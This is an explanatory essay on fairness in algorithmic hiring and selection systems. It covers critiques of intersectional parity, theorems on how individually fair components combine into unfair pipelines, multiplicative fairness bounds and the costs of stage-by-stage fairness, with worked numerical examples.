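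So parity is emergent by Wimsatt's standard, but only because it depends on how an auditor sorts people, not because the groups affect one another. The steps of a hiring process do affect one another, since each determines who reaches the next, so the fairness of the final offers depends on organization in a fuller sense. Still, someone who knew how each step treats the people who reach it could calculate who gets an offer. If trustworthiness is emergent in this sense, a developer has to know how the components fit together but doesn't have to wait for trustworthiness to arise by itself.

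"Fractal" is a metaphor, and Filippi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not mathematically a fractal. In a fractal, the pattern at a small scale repeats at larger ones. Perfect equality among the cells repeats in this way, but inequality can fade or vanish as groups merge. So the cells' rates cannot be derived from those of the larger groups. "Emergence" usually means the reverse, that properties of the whole cannot be derived from those of its parts.

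### Kong's objection

The argument also assumes that fairness consists of equal rates. The philosopher Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, denies this. She imagines an algorithm that decides admissions to a graduate programme in philosophy, with 30 white men and 3 Black women among the applicants. The rates are equal if it admits a third of each group, which is 10 white men and 1 Black woman. But by a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a doctorate in philosophy in the United States. Kong argues that equal rates would reproduce this shortage, and that a fair algorithm might have to admit two or all three of the Black women.

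Kong also objects to the focus on attributes such as race and sex, rather than on racism and sexism. In a study of commercial face-analysis software, error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for Black women and below 1% for white men. Sorting people into smaller groups reveals this gap but doesn't explain it. She looks for the explanation in who appears in the training images, who collects them and whom technology companies hire. Equalizing the error rates would change none of this. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of the field, takes up her complaint that researchers often reduce intersectionality to fairness between subgroups.

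Kong's third objection is a dilemma about where to stop dividing people. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion possible groups, many of them empty, and further division ends with single individuals. Stopping earlier means choosing which groups to protect, and she considers any such choice open to the same charge of arbitrariness as fairness gerrymandering. Filippi and colleagues cite this problem and respond by examining every level at once. They therefore don't have to choose a level, but they still have to choose the attributes. Kong gives the example of airport body scanners whose operators must select "male" or "female" for each traveller. Nonbinary people don't appear as a group at any level of an analysis built on those records.

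An experiment by Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, gives part of this critique a measurable form. They generated artificial loan decisions in which they controlled whether race and sex affected people's chances separately, only in combination, or both. To measure the effect of the combination, they used

P(both) − P(first only) − P(second only) + P(neither)

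where each P is the approval rate of people with both characteristics, only one of them, or neither. The fairness measures they tested, including those of Kearns and colleagues and Foulds and colleagues, responded more strongly to separate effects than to the effect of the combination. A small example shows how such measures can miss the difference:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Effect of the combination |
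|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate effects** | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 0 |
| **Combination only** | 30% | 70% | 70% | 30% | −80 points |

If the four groups are the same size, Kearns and colleagues' measure is 0.05 in both rows and Foulds and colleagues' ε is 0.85 in both. A developer who saw only these scores couldn't tell whether to look for two separate causes or one joint cause.

If Kong is right, the theorem shows that parity carries over from the cells to the whole, but not that fairness does, because equal rates in every cell may still be unjust. Her view is more holistic than that of Filippi and colleagues. She thinks the fairness of an admission rate depends on the history of the profession and other facts that no dataset of applicants contains. She could therefore agree with them that nobody can judge the parts in isolation, but she would reject the premise from which they derive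 this conclusion.

Kong anticipates the reply that ending oppression is beyond the scope of computer science. She agrees that computer scientists aren't solely responsible for it, but thinks the reach of their systems obliges them to work with other disciplines and the affected communities. Himmelreich and colleagues, who cite her, accept that intersectional fairness probably requires more than estimating the properties of models.

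Another reply is that Kong's alternative is hard to audit. She gives no rule for how far the admission rate of a disadvantaged group should exceed that of others, and without one an auditor can't tell whether admitting two Black women out of three is enough. Her case against face-analysis software also starts from error rates broken down by group, which is the kind of measurement she considers insufficient. Her objection is strong against anyone who treats parity as a guarantee of fairness, but it is no reason to stop measuring gaps, and she herself calls equalizing rates between intersectional groups a step forward.

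## How fair components can make an unfair system

The theorem about groups doesn't cover components, so whether fair components make a fair system is a separate question. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied systems built by connecting components that are each fair on their own. They mostly use individual fairness, with a separate distance between people for each task. Two people can be equally suited to a job but far apart as customers for kitchen equipment, and each component has to respect only the distance for its own task.

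### Competition for one advertising space

Suppose a web page has room for one advertisement. A jobs advertiser and a household-goods advertiser decide independently whether to bid for each visitor, and if both bid, the household advertiser wins. Two visitors, u and v, are equally qualified for the job, and the jobs advertiser bids on each with probability 0.8. But u is much more likely to buy household goods, so the household advertiser bids on u with probability 0.5 and on v with probability 0.1. The jobs advertisement appears only if the jobs advertiser bids and the household advertiser doesn't:

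u: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.40

v: 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72

Each advertiser is fair by its own measure. The distance between u and v as job applicants is 0, and the jobs advertiser treats them identically. The household advertiser's bids differ by 0.4, which is fair as long as u and v are at least 0.4 apart as customers. Yet their chances of seeing the job advertisement differ by 0.32, even though they are equally qualified. If the keen shoppers are mostly women, women will see fewer job advertisements, a pattern that field studies have found.

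Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes the example to any two tasks with nontrivial distances, meaning that some pairs of people are neither identical nor complete opposites. Under any tie-breaking rule, the two tasks can be decided in ways that are fair separately but become unfair when the tasks compete. The proof uses two people who differ for the task that wins ties and are not complete opposites for the task that loses, with bids set so that the difference in the first task carries over to the second.

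This doesn't mean every pair of advertisers fails. If the jobs advertiser won ties in the example, its advertisement would reach each person with probability 0.80. The household advertisement would reach u with probability 0.10 and v with probability 0.02, a difference the household measure allows. But this tie-breaking rule would fail for other visitors, such as two equally keen shoppers with different qualifications.

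Dwork and Ilvento ran simulations to see how often such failures occur when the numbers aren't carefully chosen. A university could invite each of 100 students to a seminar or to a free pizza lunch at the same hour, but not to both. Each student had a random score for each event, and each event chose its guests by a fair procedure. For the events that could lose a guest to the other event, between 14% and 42% of pairs of students had chances of an invitation that differed by more than the event's own measure allowed, depending on how the university settled double invitations. The average excess was 3 to 7 percentage points, though the worst pair in a simulation was typically 12 to 41 points over the limit. The scores were artificial, so these percentages aren't estimates for real advertising.

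An employer could also exploit competition. Dwork and Ilvento imagine one that wants to hire men for a technical job and knows that women more often emphasize teamwork in their CVs. It advertises a single management post so aggressively to people with teamwork skills that many women see that advertisement instead of the one for the technical job.

Well-meant corrections can hide the problem without solving it. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, 30 of whom are new mothers. The household advertiser bids only on the new mothers and always outbids the jobs advertiser. If the jobs advertiser bids on everyone with probability 0.7, it will reach about 70 men and 49 women. If it notices the gap and starts bidding on every woman, it will reach about 70 men and 70 women, which is demographic parity, but still none of the 30 new mothers. This is fairness gerrymandering again,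 but here the jobs advertiser can't find the excluded group in its own data. It probably doesn't record who is a parent, and collecting that information may be illegal.

### When one acceptance is enough

Students usually apply to several universities and need only one of them to accept. If two universities decide independently and each accepts a student with probability p, the student's chance of at least one place is 1 − (1 − p)².

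Take one student with a chance of 0.5 at each university and another with a chance of 0.01, and suppose they are 0.49 apart in qualification. Each university is just within the limit. But after two applications, their chances of a place are 0.75 and about 0.02, a gap of 0.73. In general, for two students with chances p and q, the gap after two applications is

(p − q) × (2 − p − q)

which is larger than the original gap whenever p + q is less than 1.

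The gap between the two students' chances eventually shrinks as they make more applications, because both become almost certain of a place. With chances of 0.5 and 0.1 at each university, the gap rises from 0.40 after one application to a peak of 0.60 after three, and doesn't fall below 0.40 again until the ninth. Dwork and Ilvento expect most students to make five or ten applications, which is too few to close the gap. They prove that for any nontrivial measure of qualification, some set of fair universities is unfair in combination, even if every student applies to all of them. In practice, students don't all apply to the same number. If two equally good students each have a chance of 0.5 at any university, but one can afford one application fee and the other two, their chances of a place are 0.5 and 0.75.

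Group measures behave differently from individual ones here. Suppose that half of group A has a chance of 1 at each university and half has a chance of 0.5, while everyone in group B has a chance of 0.75:

| | One application | Two applications |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A, stronger half** | 1 | 1 |
| **Group A, weaker half** | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **Group A, average** | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| **Group B, everyone** | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

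The two groups have parity after one application but not after two, because a second chance doesn't help the half of group A that was already certain of a place, so group B gains more on average. Yet no two people's chances of admission have moved further apart. The gap between the two halves of group A shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, and everyone in group B is closer to both halves than before. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that the group measure can mislead. The universities could restore parity by giving everyone the same chance, but that would mean ignoring real differences in qualification within group A "to satisfy a technicality".

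About six fewer in every hundred members of group A get a place, which might matter to someone who cares how many people from each group reach university. But this gap isn't evidence that the second application caused similar individuals to be treated less equally.

### When an applicant must pass every step

Unlike in the university case, one rejection in hiring is usually final, so a candidate has to pass every step. If two independent steps each pass one person with probability p and another with probability q, the gap between their chances of passing both is (p − q) × (p + q), which is larger than p − q whenever p + q is more than 1. For example, chances of 0.9 and 0.5 at each step become 0.81 and 0.25 over both steps, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.56.

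The steps may also judge people by different measures. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten students with identical academic records, all of whom a university admits. Two can pay the fees, five need help with a quarter of the cost, and three need help with all of it. The financial aid office can't fund everyone, so it offers each of the ten a full package with the same probability, say 0.5. Neither office has treated any two students differently, but the two who can pay are certain to be able to attend, while the other eight have only a 0.5 chance because their families have less money.

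The admissions office uses academic merit and the aid office may use financial need, but neither measure is automatically right for an auditor judging who gets to study. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that the final measure should be closer to academic merit in this case. They prove that fair steps can combine unfairly whenever two people differ, but not completely, under both steps' measures and are no further apart under the final measure than under either of those.

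Demographic parity in the final hires depends on whether the same people pass both steps. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job. When tested on all 200, the CV model and the interview each pass 50 women and 50 men. If the same 50 women pass both steps, but the 50 men who pass the CV model all fail the interview, the employer will hire 50 women and no men. Both fairness certificates would be accurate, but the interview's certificate would be based on all 200 applicants, while the interviewers meet only the 100 whom the CV model forwards. If the interview were tested on those 100, it would pass all the women and none of the men.

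### A fixed number of places

In these examples, one person's result doesn't affect anyone else's. But when an employer considers applicants in order for a fixed number of jobs, each acceptance leaves fewer jobs for later applicants. Friends of current employees may hear about a vacancy first and apply before anyone else. Dwork and Ilvento also describe a loan officer who sees only each applicant's risk category, but whose software sorts the files by surname. If the money runs out, an applicant named Adams will have had a better chance of getting a loan than one named Zhang.

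An employer who can wait for all the applications can hire fairly by putting the applicants in random order and applying a fair test to each in turn until the jobs are filled. If the number of applicants left equals the number of unfilled jobs, the employer hires them all. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this procedure is individually fair whenever the test is.

No procedure is fair if the employer has to answer each applicant immediately, doesn't know how many will come, and can't control their order. Suppose it must fill two jobs. Since there might be only two applicants, it has to accept the first two. A third applicant then has no chance, however similar she is to them. Knowing the number of applicants in advance would be enough to make a fair procedure possible. With three applicants, the employer could choose two of the three positions in the queue at random, giving each person a two-thirds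 chance, but it would be hiring without regard to merit.

Demographic parity is possible even when the number of applicants is unknown, as long as the employer knows what share of the jobs each group should get. It can hire the first women and the first men to arrive until each share is full. But if the best men and the worst women apply first, it will hire them, and the result will still satisfy demographic parity. The employer may later cite the women's performance as a reason to hire fewer women.

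A requirement on the whole system can also make individual fairness impossible. Suppose a college has 100 places and needs half of its students to pay full fees. Only 50 applicants can pay and 250 can't. Each of the 50 has five equally able counterparts among the 250. The college has to admit all 50 who can pay, which leaves 50 places for the other 250. Whatever selection method it uses, some equally able applicants will have chances of admission that differ by at least 0.8. The unfairness comes from the top-down requirement, so improving the components can't remove it.

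### Unfair components in a fair system

Conversely, a component that looks unfair in isolation may make the whole system fair. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a school where football trials come before orchestra auditions and players who make the team can't join the orchestra. Suppose two students, u and v, are equally good musicians, but the team takes u with probability 0.5 and v with probability 0.1. Then u reaches the audition with probability 0.5 and v with probability 0.9.

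If the orchestra accepts each with probability 0.8, their overall chances are 0.40 and 0.72, as in the advertising example. To correct this, the orchestra can find the person who is least likely to reach the audition and hold everyone else back to the same level. It therefore considers v only with probability 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and turns v away otherwise:

u: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

v: 0.9 × (0.5 / 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.40

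An auditor who tested the orchestra alone would find that it accepts u with probability 0.80 and v with probability 0.44, although they play equally well, and would wrongly conclude that the whole system is unfair. A system can therefore be fair even if some of its parts are not.

The correction works only if everyone has some chance of reaching the audition and the orchestra knows what that chance is. If the football coach starts choosing differently, the correction creates unfairness. A competing company may refuse to reveal whom it targets, and sharing this information could also violate people's privacy.

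Dwork and Ilvento offer another repair that doesn't require this knowledge. The web page first picks one of the two tasks at random, with the same probabilities for every visitor, and then runs that task's fair procedure. If that task's advertiser doesn't bid, the space stays empty. This multiplies each person's chance for a task by the same number, so no gap between people's chances can grow. The repair preserves demographic parity and equal opportunity for the same reason.

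For u and v, the different arrangements give these probabilities, where the lottery picks each task half the time:

| | Jobs ad reaches u / v | Household ad reaches u / v | Space stays empty for u / v |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Household advertiser wins ties** | 0.40 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.18 |
| **Same, but jobs advertiser bids less on v** | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.50 |
| **Lottery between the tasks** | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.55 |

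Both repairs make the jobs advertisement fair by showing it to v less often, and neither helps u. A platform could introduce the lottery without the advertisers' cooperation, but the household advertiser would lose half its audience and the platform would lose revenue from the empty spaces. In the simulation with the students, the lottery reduced the total benefit from invitations by about half, or by about 40% after Dwork and Ilvento raised everyone's chances by a tenth to compensate. They expect practical use to require a less wasteful method.

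### Why pipelines can be worse

If a hiring process consists of two independent tests that everyone takes, and two people pass each test with probabilities p and q, their chances of passing both differ by p² − q², or (p + q)(p − q). This is at most double the gap on one test, because p + q can't exceed 2. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that there is no such limit when people drop out along the way and later decisions depend on who remains.

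Suppose 20 equally able people apply for work in four fixed teams of five. One manager hires a team by lottery, so each applicant has a 25% chance of getting the job. A second manager then gives everyone on the hired team a bonus, but only if it is team A. Each decision passes its own fairness test, because the lottery gives all applicants the same chance and the second manager treats teammates alike. But members of team A get a bonus if they are hired, while equally able members of the other teams do not. The second test can't detect this because it only compares teammates with each other.

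Good intentions can produce a similar result. In one of the paper's examples, a company has struggled to keep minority employees, so it puts its most able minority recruits on the same team for mutual support. It spreads the most able majority recruits across the other teams. Later it promotes one person from each team. On a team of four equally able minority employees, each has a 25% chance. A majority employee as able as them may be 0.8 ahead of all three colleagues on another team. The fairness limit for that team would allow this employee an 85% chance and each colleague a 5% chance.

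Spreading out the minority recruits as well would improve their chances of promotion. But if the company paid bonuses according to each team's average performance, those recruits could lose money by working apart from other able people. The fairness of the team assignments therefore depends on a pay policy that may not exist yet. A company with bad intentions could use this dependence to disguise discrimination, since each stage would pass its own audit. The paper's remedy is to design the first stage so that it stays fair under a family of later policies, which requires the company to decide in advance what those policies may do.

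### Ratios instead of differences

Differential privacy mathematically limits what published results can reveal about any one person. When an organization publishes several results, the privacy losses add up to at most a known total. Dwork and Ilvento point out that fairness has no equivalent rule, because combining components can make a gap grow or shrink. But Mossé (2023) argues in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition* that this problem arises partly because they measure gaps by subtraction.

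Subtraction is lenient when chances are small. Suppose one person has a 1% chance of an offer from any employer and a similar person has no chance at all. The difference of one percentage point is easily small enough to count as fair. But if both apply to 100 employers, one has a 63% chance of at least one offer and the other still has none. Mossé instead limits the ratio:

p(u) ≤ p(v) × e^d(u, v)

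Here p(u) and p(v) are the chances for persons u and v, and d(u, v) is the distance between the two people. Under this rule, if one person has a 1% chance, a similar person can't have a zero chance, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Foulds and colleagues' measure similarly limits ratios between groups.

Mossé proves that when one acceptance is enough, the ratio between two people's final chances never exceeds the largest ratio allowed at any single component. If two people have chances of 1% and 0.5% at each of 100 employers, the ratio at each employer is 2. Their chances of at least one offer are 63% and 39%, a ratio of about 1.6. When an applicant has to pass every step, the allowed ratios multiply. Four steps that each allow a ratio of 1.25, the equivalent of four fifths, allow a final ratio of about 2.4. Mossé also shows that no stricter general guarantee is possible in either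 case.

Unfairness can still grow across the steps of a hiring process, but only by a predictable amount. An employer that wants a final ratio of at most 1.25 could limit each of four steps to a ratio of about 1.057, and each team could check its own step against that limit.

The result applies only to components that decide independently, so it doesn't cover pipelines in which later decisions depend on who remains. It also doesn't solve the problem of competition. Suppose the household advertiser always bids on u and bids on v half the time, so that the ratio of its chances of bidding on them is 2. If it wins whenever both advertisers bid, the jobs advertisement never reaches u but reaches v with probability 0.4. This can happen because one task in a competition receives only the people not selected for the other, and a limit on the ratio of two people's chances of acceptance doesn't limit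 the ratio of their chances of rejection.

### Testing the whole and testing the pieces

In *Policy Advice and Best Practices on Bias and Fairness in AI*, an article reprinted in Ferrara's 2026 thesis, Alvarez and colleagues draw general advice from Dwork and Ilvento's work. Because fair components may form an unfair system, they argue that bias in a system of software, people and procedures must be analysed "as a whole, not by pieces". They add that a system's designers, its users and the people subject to its decisions are unlikely to have the same objectives.

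The theorems support analysing the whole system because they prove that some fair components combine into an unfair one. Certifying each component separately therefore can't guarantee a fair outcome. But the theorems don't prove that separate tests are uninformative, so they don't justify abandoning them. Dwork and Ilvento conclude only that testing components "without understanding of the whole system" is not enough to call the system either fair or unfair.

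An auditor who has measured the two advertisers' bids separately, and knows that they bid independently and who wins ties, can calculate the probabilities of 0.40 and 0.72 without observing the combined system. The separate measurements are therefore useful for assessing the system, even though finding each advertiser fair doesn't establish that the system is fair. They also help explain the gap between the two probabilities. A regulator who saw only the final probabilities might blame the jobs advertiser, even though its separate test shows that it bid equally on both people.

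Dwork and colleagues object that testing only the whole pipeline gives the designers of a single stage little guidance on what to change, and locks a company into the exact pipeline it tested, although pay policies often have to change. Such a test can also miss unfairness. Suppose Alice and Bob differ by 0.1 in qualification and each has a 10% chance of getting a job. If hired, Alice is certain to be promoted and Bob has no chance of promotion. At the start of the process, their chances of promotion are therefore 10% and 0%. This difference of 0.1 is no larger than their difference in qualification, so the whole pipeline passes. To find the unfairness, an auditor has to compare promotion chances among only the people hired, where the difference is 1, the largest possible.

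Alvarez and colleagues seem to accept this in practice. Elsewhere in the same article, they recommend dividing the development of an AI system into stages because this helps people examine possible harms and anticipate new ones. Analyzing a system in stages is compatible with what Dwork and Ilvento proved, provided that someone also works out the combined effect of the stages.

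## When fair parts do make a fair whole

When each stage of a process only passes some people on to the next, working out the combined effect of the stages takes nothing more than multiplication. For a hiring process with k stages,

P(hired | women) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

where r₁ is the share of women applicants who pass the first stage, r₂ is the share who pass the second stage among the women who reach it, and so on. If men pass every stage at the same rates as women, the two products are equal. Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply, the CV model forwards 40% of each group, the interviewers approve 25% of the people they meet, and the managers make offers to half of those. Then 20 women and 30 men get offers, which is 5% of each group.

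Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, prove that if every stage of a process selects the groups at equal rates (local fairness), the final selection does too (global fairness). This holds for any number of stages, and for equal opportunity as well as demographic parity. They also show that an auditor can measure local fairness by counting those selected at each stage as a share of either the people who reached that stage or all the original applicants. If the groups' rates are equal at every stage by one measure, they are equal by the other.

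The stages don't have to be independent. The interviewers can read or even copy the CV model's scores, because r₂ already describes the people the model let through. This doesn't contradict Dwork and Ilvento, whose impossibility results mostly concern individual fairness, competing tasks, or systems in which one acceptance is enough.

### Testing in isolation and in place

The multiplication works only if the auditor measures each stage in place. Suppose that two groups of 100 people apply, and that an auditor tests the CV model and the interview separately on all 200:

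| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass the CV model** | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| **Pass the interview, if everyone takes it** | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| **Pass both** | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| **Pass the interview, among those the CV model forwards** | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Each step has parity on its own, but the two steps mostly favour the same people in group A and different people in group B, so the employer hires four times as many people from group A.

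Isolated tests are more informative about steps that reject few people. If two steps pass shares a and b of a group, the share that passes both is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. If each step passes 50% of each group, anywhere from 0% to 50% of a group can pass both, so equal pass rates at each step don't guarantee any minimum ratio between the groups' final selection rates. If each step passes 95% of each group, between 90% and 95% pass both, and the ratio is at least 0.947. An isolated test is therefore useful for a check that removes only incomplete applications, although one group's overall rejection rate could still be twice the other's (10% against 5%).

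In-place tests also have drawbacks. A vendor can't run one before the customer has assembled the rest of the process, and the result may no longer hold once an earlier stage changes. Few people also reach the later stages. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, studied records of about 799,000 applicants to eight US technology companies. The average vacancy attracted 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the initial screening, 7 got past the first interview and 2 received offers. Seven people are too few to compare women's and men's rates reliably. An auditor can pool many vacancies, but if some are much harder to get than others, pooling can create or hide gaps, as it did with the university departments.

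### Small gaps multiply

Ratios between groups multiply across stages, just as Mossé's limits on the ratio between two people's chances do. If men pass each of three stages at a rate of 50% and women at 40%, every stage just meets the four-fifths threshold, but the final rates are 12.5% and 6.4%:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

Multiplying the worst ratios allowed at each stage gives the lowest possible ratio for the whole process. The actual ratio can be higher, because a stage that favours women can offset one that favours men.

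In *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of selection by fallible judges, Arbuzov (2026) suggests that this compounding partly explains the "leaky pipeline", in which a disadvantaged group's share shrinks from one career stage to the next. Candidates' own choices are another documented cause, so a shrinking share alone doesn't show that the judges are biased.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that equal-opportunity ratios multiply across stages, even with deliberate preference for minority applicants. If qualified minority applicants pass one stage at least 1 + ε times as often as qualified majority applicants, and the next stage at least 1 + δ times as often, they pass both at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times as often. In the paper's example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. Tripling the minority's relative chance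 at either the interview or the hiring stage gives an expected 1.5 majority hires and 0.5 minority hires. In practice the early stage can matter more, because an employer that interviews only one or two minority applicants has little room to correct the imbalance later.

Their result holds only if both stages use the same definition of "qualified". Suppose 100 women and 100 men would do a job well, but only 50 of these women and 80 of these men have well-written CVs, perhaps because fewer of the women had anyone to advise them. The CV model forwards 80% of the people with well-written CVs in each group and nobody else, so it forwards 40 of the capable women and 64 of the capable men. The interviewers then approve 75% of the capable people they meet in each group, which leaves 30 women and 48 men. Each stage provides equal opportunity by its own definition, but capable women are approved at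 only 0.625 times the rate of capable men. The CV model's team would have noticed the problem if it had counted how many capable people the model forwarded, but that count requires the definition used at the end of the process. Checking equal opportunity stage by stage therefore requires first deciding, for the whole process, who counts as qualified.

### The cost of fairness at every stage

Local fairness is sufficient for a fair result but not necessary, and requiring it can make the selection worse. Emelianov and colleagues measured this loss in terms of precision, the share of the selected people who turn out to be good choices. They divided the best precision a two-stage process can reach when only the final selection has to be fair by the best it can reach when both stages have to be. They used the Adult and COMPAS data and a set of German credit records, reduced each to six features,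 and tried many ways of dividing the features between the stages. For demographic parity, with 30% of people selected at the end, the ratio reached 1.6 on the Adult data and stayed much closer to 1 on the other two.

Emelianov and colleagues describe this as a 60% reduction in precision, which is a slip. A ratio of 1.6 means that the process with only a final requirement is 60% more precise, as with 80% against 50%. The locally fair process loses

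1 − 1/1.6 = 37.5%

The loss from requiring each stage to be fair was greatest when only the second stage had data on the protected attribute. Suppose the first stage has data only on whether applicants hold a certificate that predicts good work, and a larger share of men than women hold it. If the first stage favours certificate holders, it forwards a larger share of the men. Without data on sex, it can forward equal shares of men and women only by ignoring the certificate. A process that has to be fair only at the end can use the certificate in the first stage and correct the imbalance in the second, when data on sex is available.

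Constraining only the end of the process can instead make the middle very unequal. In the same experiments, the two groups' first-stage rates differed by up to 60 percentage points. For example, an employer could interview 80% of the men and 20% of the women, then hire a quarter of the men it interviewed and all of the women it interviewed. It would hire 20% of each group, but 60% of the men would have prepared for an interview and been rejected, while 80% of the women would never have had one.

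The largest differences of this kind arose when the employer could observe the protected attribute at the first stage, which is also when local fairness reduced the quality of hires least. So Emelianov and colleagues see two reasonable designs. The employer can reveal the attribute at the start and require equal rates at every stage, or hide it at the first stage and require equal rates only at the end. In a few of their cases, neither design would have worked well, because local fairness greatly reduced the quality of hires and the process without it was very unequal partway through. Their calculations assume that the employer knows exactly how applicants' features relate to their quality, so a real employer would probably do worse under either design.

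Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, reach a more favourable result for equal opportunity. Their employer gives applicants a fixed series of cheap tests before an expensive interview. It knows how often qualified and unqualified members of each group pass each test, and it chooses what share of those who pass or fail will continue. They prove that requiring equal opportunity at every stage doesn't lower the best achievable precision, here the share of interviewed people who are qualified. But it can lower recall, the share of qualified people who get an interview. One of their examples has two tests with these pass rates:

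| | Group A: qualified / unqualified | Group B: qualified / unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| **Test 1** | 75% / 0% | 50% / 25% |
| **Test 2** | 50% / 25% | 75% / 0% |

If only the final outcome has to be fair, the employer can use test 1 for group A and test 2 for group B. It then interviews 75% of the qualified people in each group and nobody unqualified. If every stage has to be fair, the employer still needs test 1 to exclude the unqualified members of A, but that test also rejects a quarter of the qualified members, so the first stage has to drop a quarter of the qualified members of B too. At the second stage, test 2 rejects a quarter of the remaining qualified members of B, so the employer has to drop the same share of A. Only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of the qualified people in each group get an interview.

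Equalized odds also compares pass rates among unqualified people, and requiring it at every stage can reduce hiring accuracy far more. Suppose test 1 passes half of group B regardless of qualification, and test 2 does the same to group A. An employer that must satisfy equalized odds at each stage has to ignore test 1 for group A, because the test gives no information about group B. It has to ignore test 2 for group B for the same reason. Using test 1 only for group A and test 2 only for group B would satisfy equalized odds at the end and send only qualified people to interview.

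The two papers are easier to reconcile than their headline results suggest. In Blum and colleagues' model, the employer knows each applicant's group at every stage, and Emelianov and colleagues also found that stage-by-stage fairness sacrifices little in that situation. When Blum and colleagues forbid the employer to use group membership, the best fair policy can be much worse, and in some cases it has to bypass every test. Stage-by-stage fairness therefore sacrifices the least when an employer is able and allowed to treat people differently according to their group.

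### An equal shortlist and an unbiased manager

Many employers intervene only at the shortlist, partly because, as Parasurama and Ipeirotis note, US employment law prohibits hiring quotas. The best-known example is the Rooney Rule in American football, which requires teams to interview at least one ethnic-minority candidate for a head coaching job. Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues write in *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles* that the evidence on whether such rules work is inconclusive.

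Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated a stronger rule, which requires equal numbers of women and men on the shortlist, for jobs where fewer women than men applied. Women made up 31% of the applicants and 50% of the shortlist, but only 41% of the people who got past the first interview. In engineering and technical jobs, women's share after the first interview was 36%. The simulated managers held everyone to the same standard, so prejudice at the interview doesn't explain the fall.

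The effect of an equal shortlist depends on how similarly the two stages assess candidates. To fill half the shortlist from a smaller pool of women, the screening algorithm has to go further down its ranking of women than its ranking of men. The women on the shortlist therefore have lower screening scores on average. If the manager uses the same criteria as the algorithm, she will rate them lower too and undo the intervention. In the model, a correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores removes the effect of the equal shortlist, and a correlation of 0 preserves it in full. Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated an average correlation of 0.43, with 0.49 for finance jobs and 0.35 for legal and public relations jobs. They suggest that the algorithm and the manager can both assess hard skills from a CV, which makes their judgements more alike.

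These averages also show a weakness in in-place tests. Women were about 2.2 times as likely as men to reach the shortlist and about 0.69 times as likely to pass the interview, so their overall chance was about 1.5 times men's. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to the interview in place would fail a manager who held everyone to the same standard. The auditor would be right that the gap appears at the interview, but an earlier decision about whom to interview caused it.

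Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend a screening algorithm that complements the manager. It predicts both how good each applicant is and how the manager will score them, then picks strong applicants so that the women and men on the shortlist have similar predicted manager scores. In their simulations, this raised women's share of hires with little loss of quality, though no company in their data has tested it. The designer of such an algorithm works on only one component but has to know a good deal about the next one, the manager.

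Similarity matters in a different way when several judges score the same applicant and the employer averages their scores. In Arbuzov's model, k judges whose individual biases have a correlation of ρ remove bias as well as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. For twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 1.1. Their random errors mostly cancel, so the panel's scores become more consistent but remain almost as biased as one member's. Twelve biased judges with unrelated biases could give a nearly fair average, provided that they don't all share some further bias, which no average removes. These figures follow from the model's assumptions. Of the 31 documented patterns that Arbuzov tries to explain, only one, from peer review, comes with a comparison between predicted and measured sizes.

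### Rankings that multiply scores

Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, often combine components by multiplying scores instead of filtering in sequence. One model may predict whether a user will click on a book and another how highly the user will rate it after clicking. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, give an example with four books:

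| Author | Click probability | Predicted rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-white** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| **Non-white** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| **White** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| **White** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Each model alone ranks one book by a non-white author and one by a white author in the top two. Multiplying the two models' scores puts both books by white authors on top. Each book by a non-white author has one very high and one very low score, which give a smaller product than two middling scores with the same sum.

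Wang and colleagues prove that fairness carries over from two models to the product of their scores under a symmetry condition. They count a ranking as fair if each group has an equal share of the top half, which means that the groups have the same median score. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Medians don't generally add up, but averages do, and a symmetric distribution has the same average and median. So if each group's log scores are symmetric for both models, and their sum is too, equal medians for each model guarantee equal medians for the product. The theorem doesn't apply to the four books because the two groups' medians are unequal on the log scale, where the non-white authors' median corresponds to a score of 0.20 and the white authors' to 0.245.

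They then simulated 1,000 items in each of two groups, with group A scoring higher on both models. The gap is the difference between the groups' exposure divided by their total exposure, where items near the top of the list count most. To "fix" a model, they gave group B the same distribution of scores as group A while keeping the order within each group:

| | Scores independent in both groups | Scores anti-correlated in group B |
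|---|---|---|
| **Neither model fixed** | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| **First model fixed** | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| **Second model fixed** | 0.37 | 0.46 |
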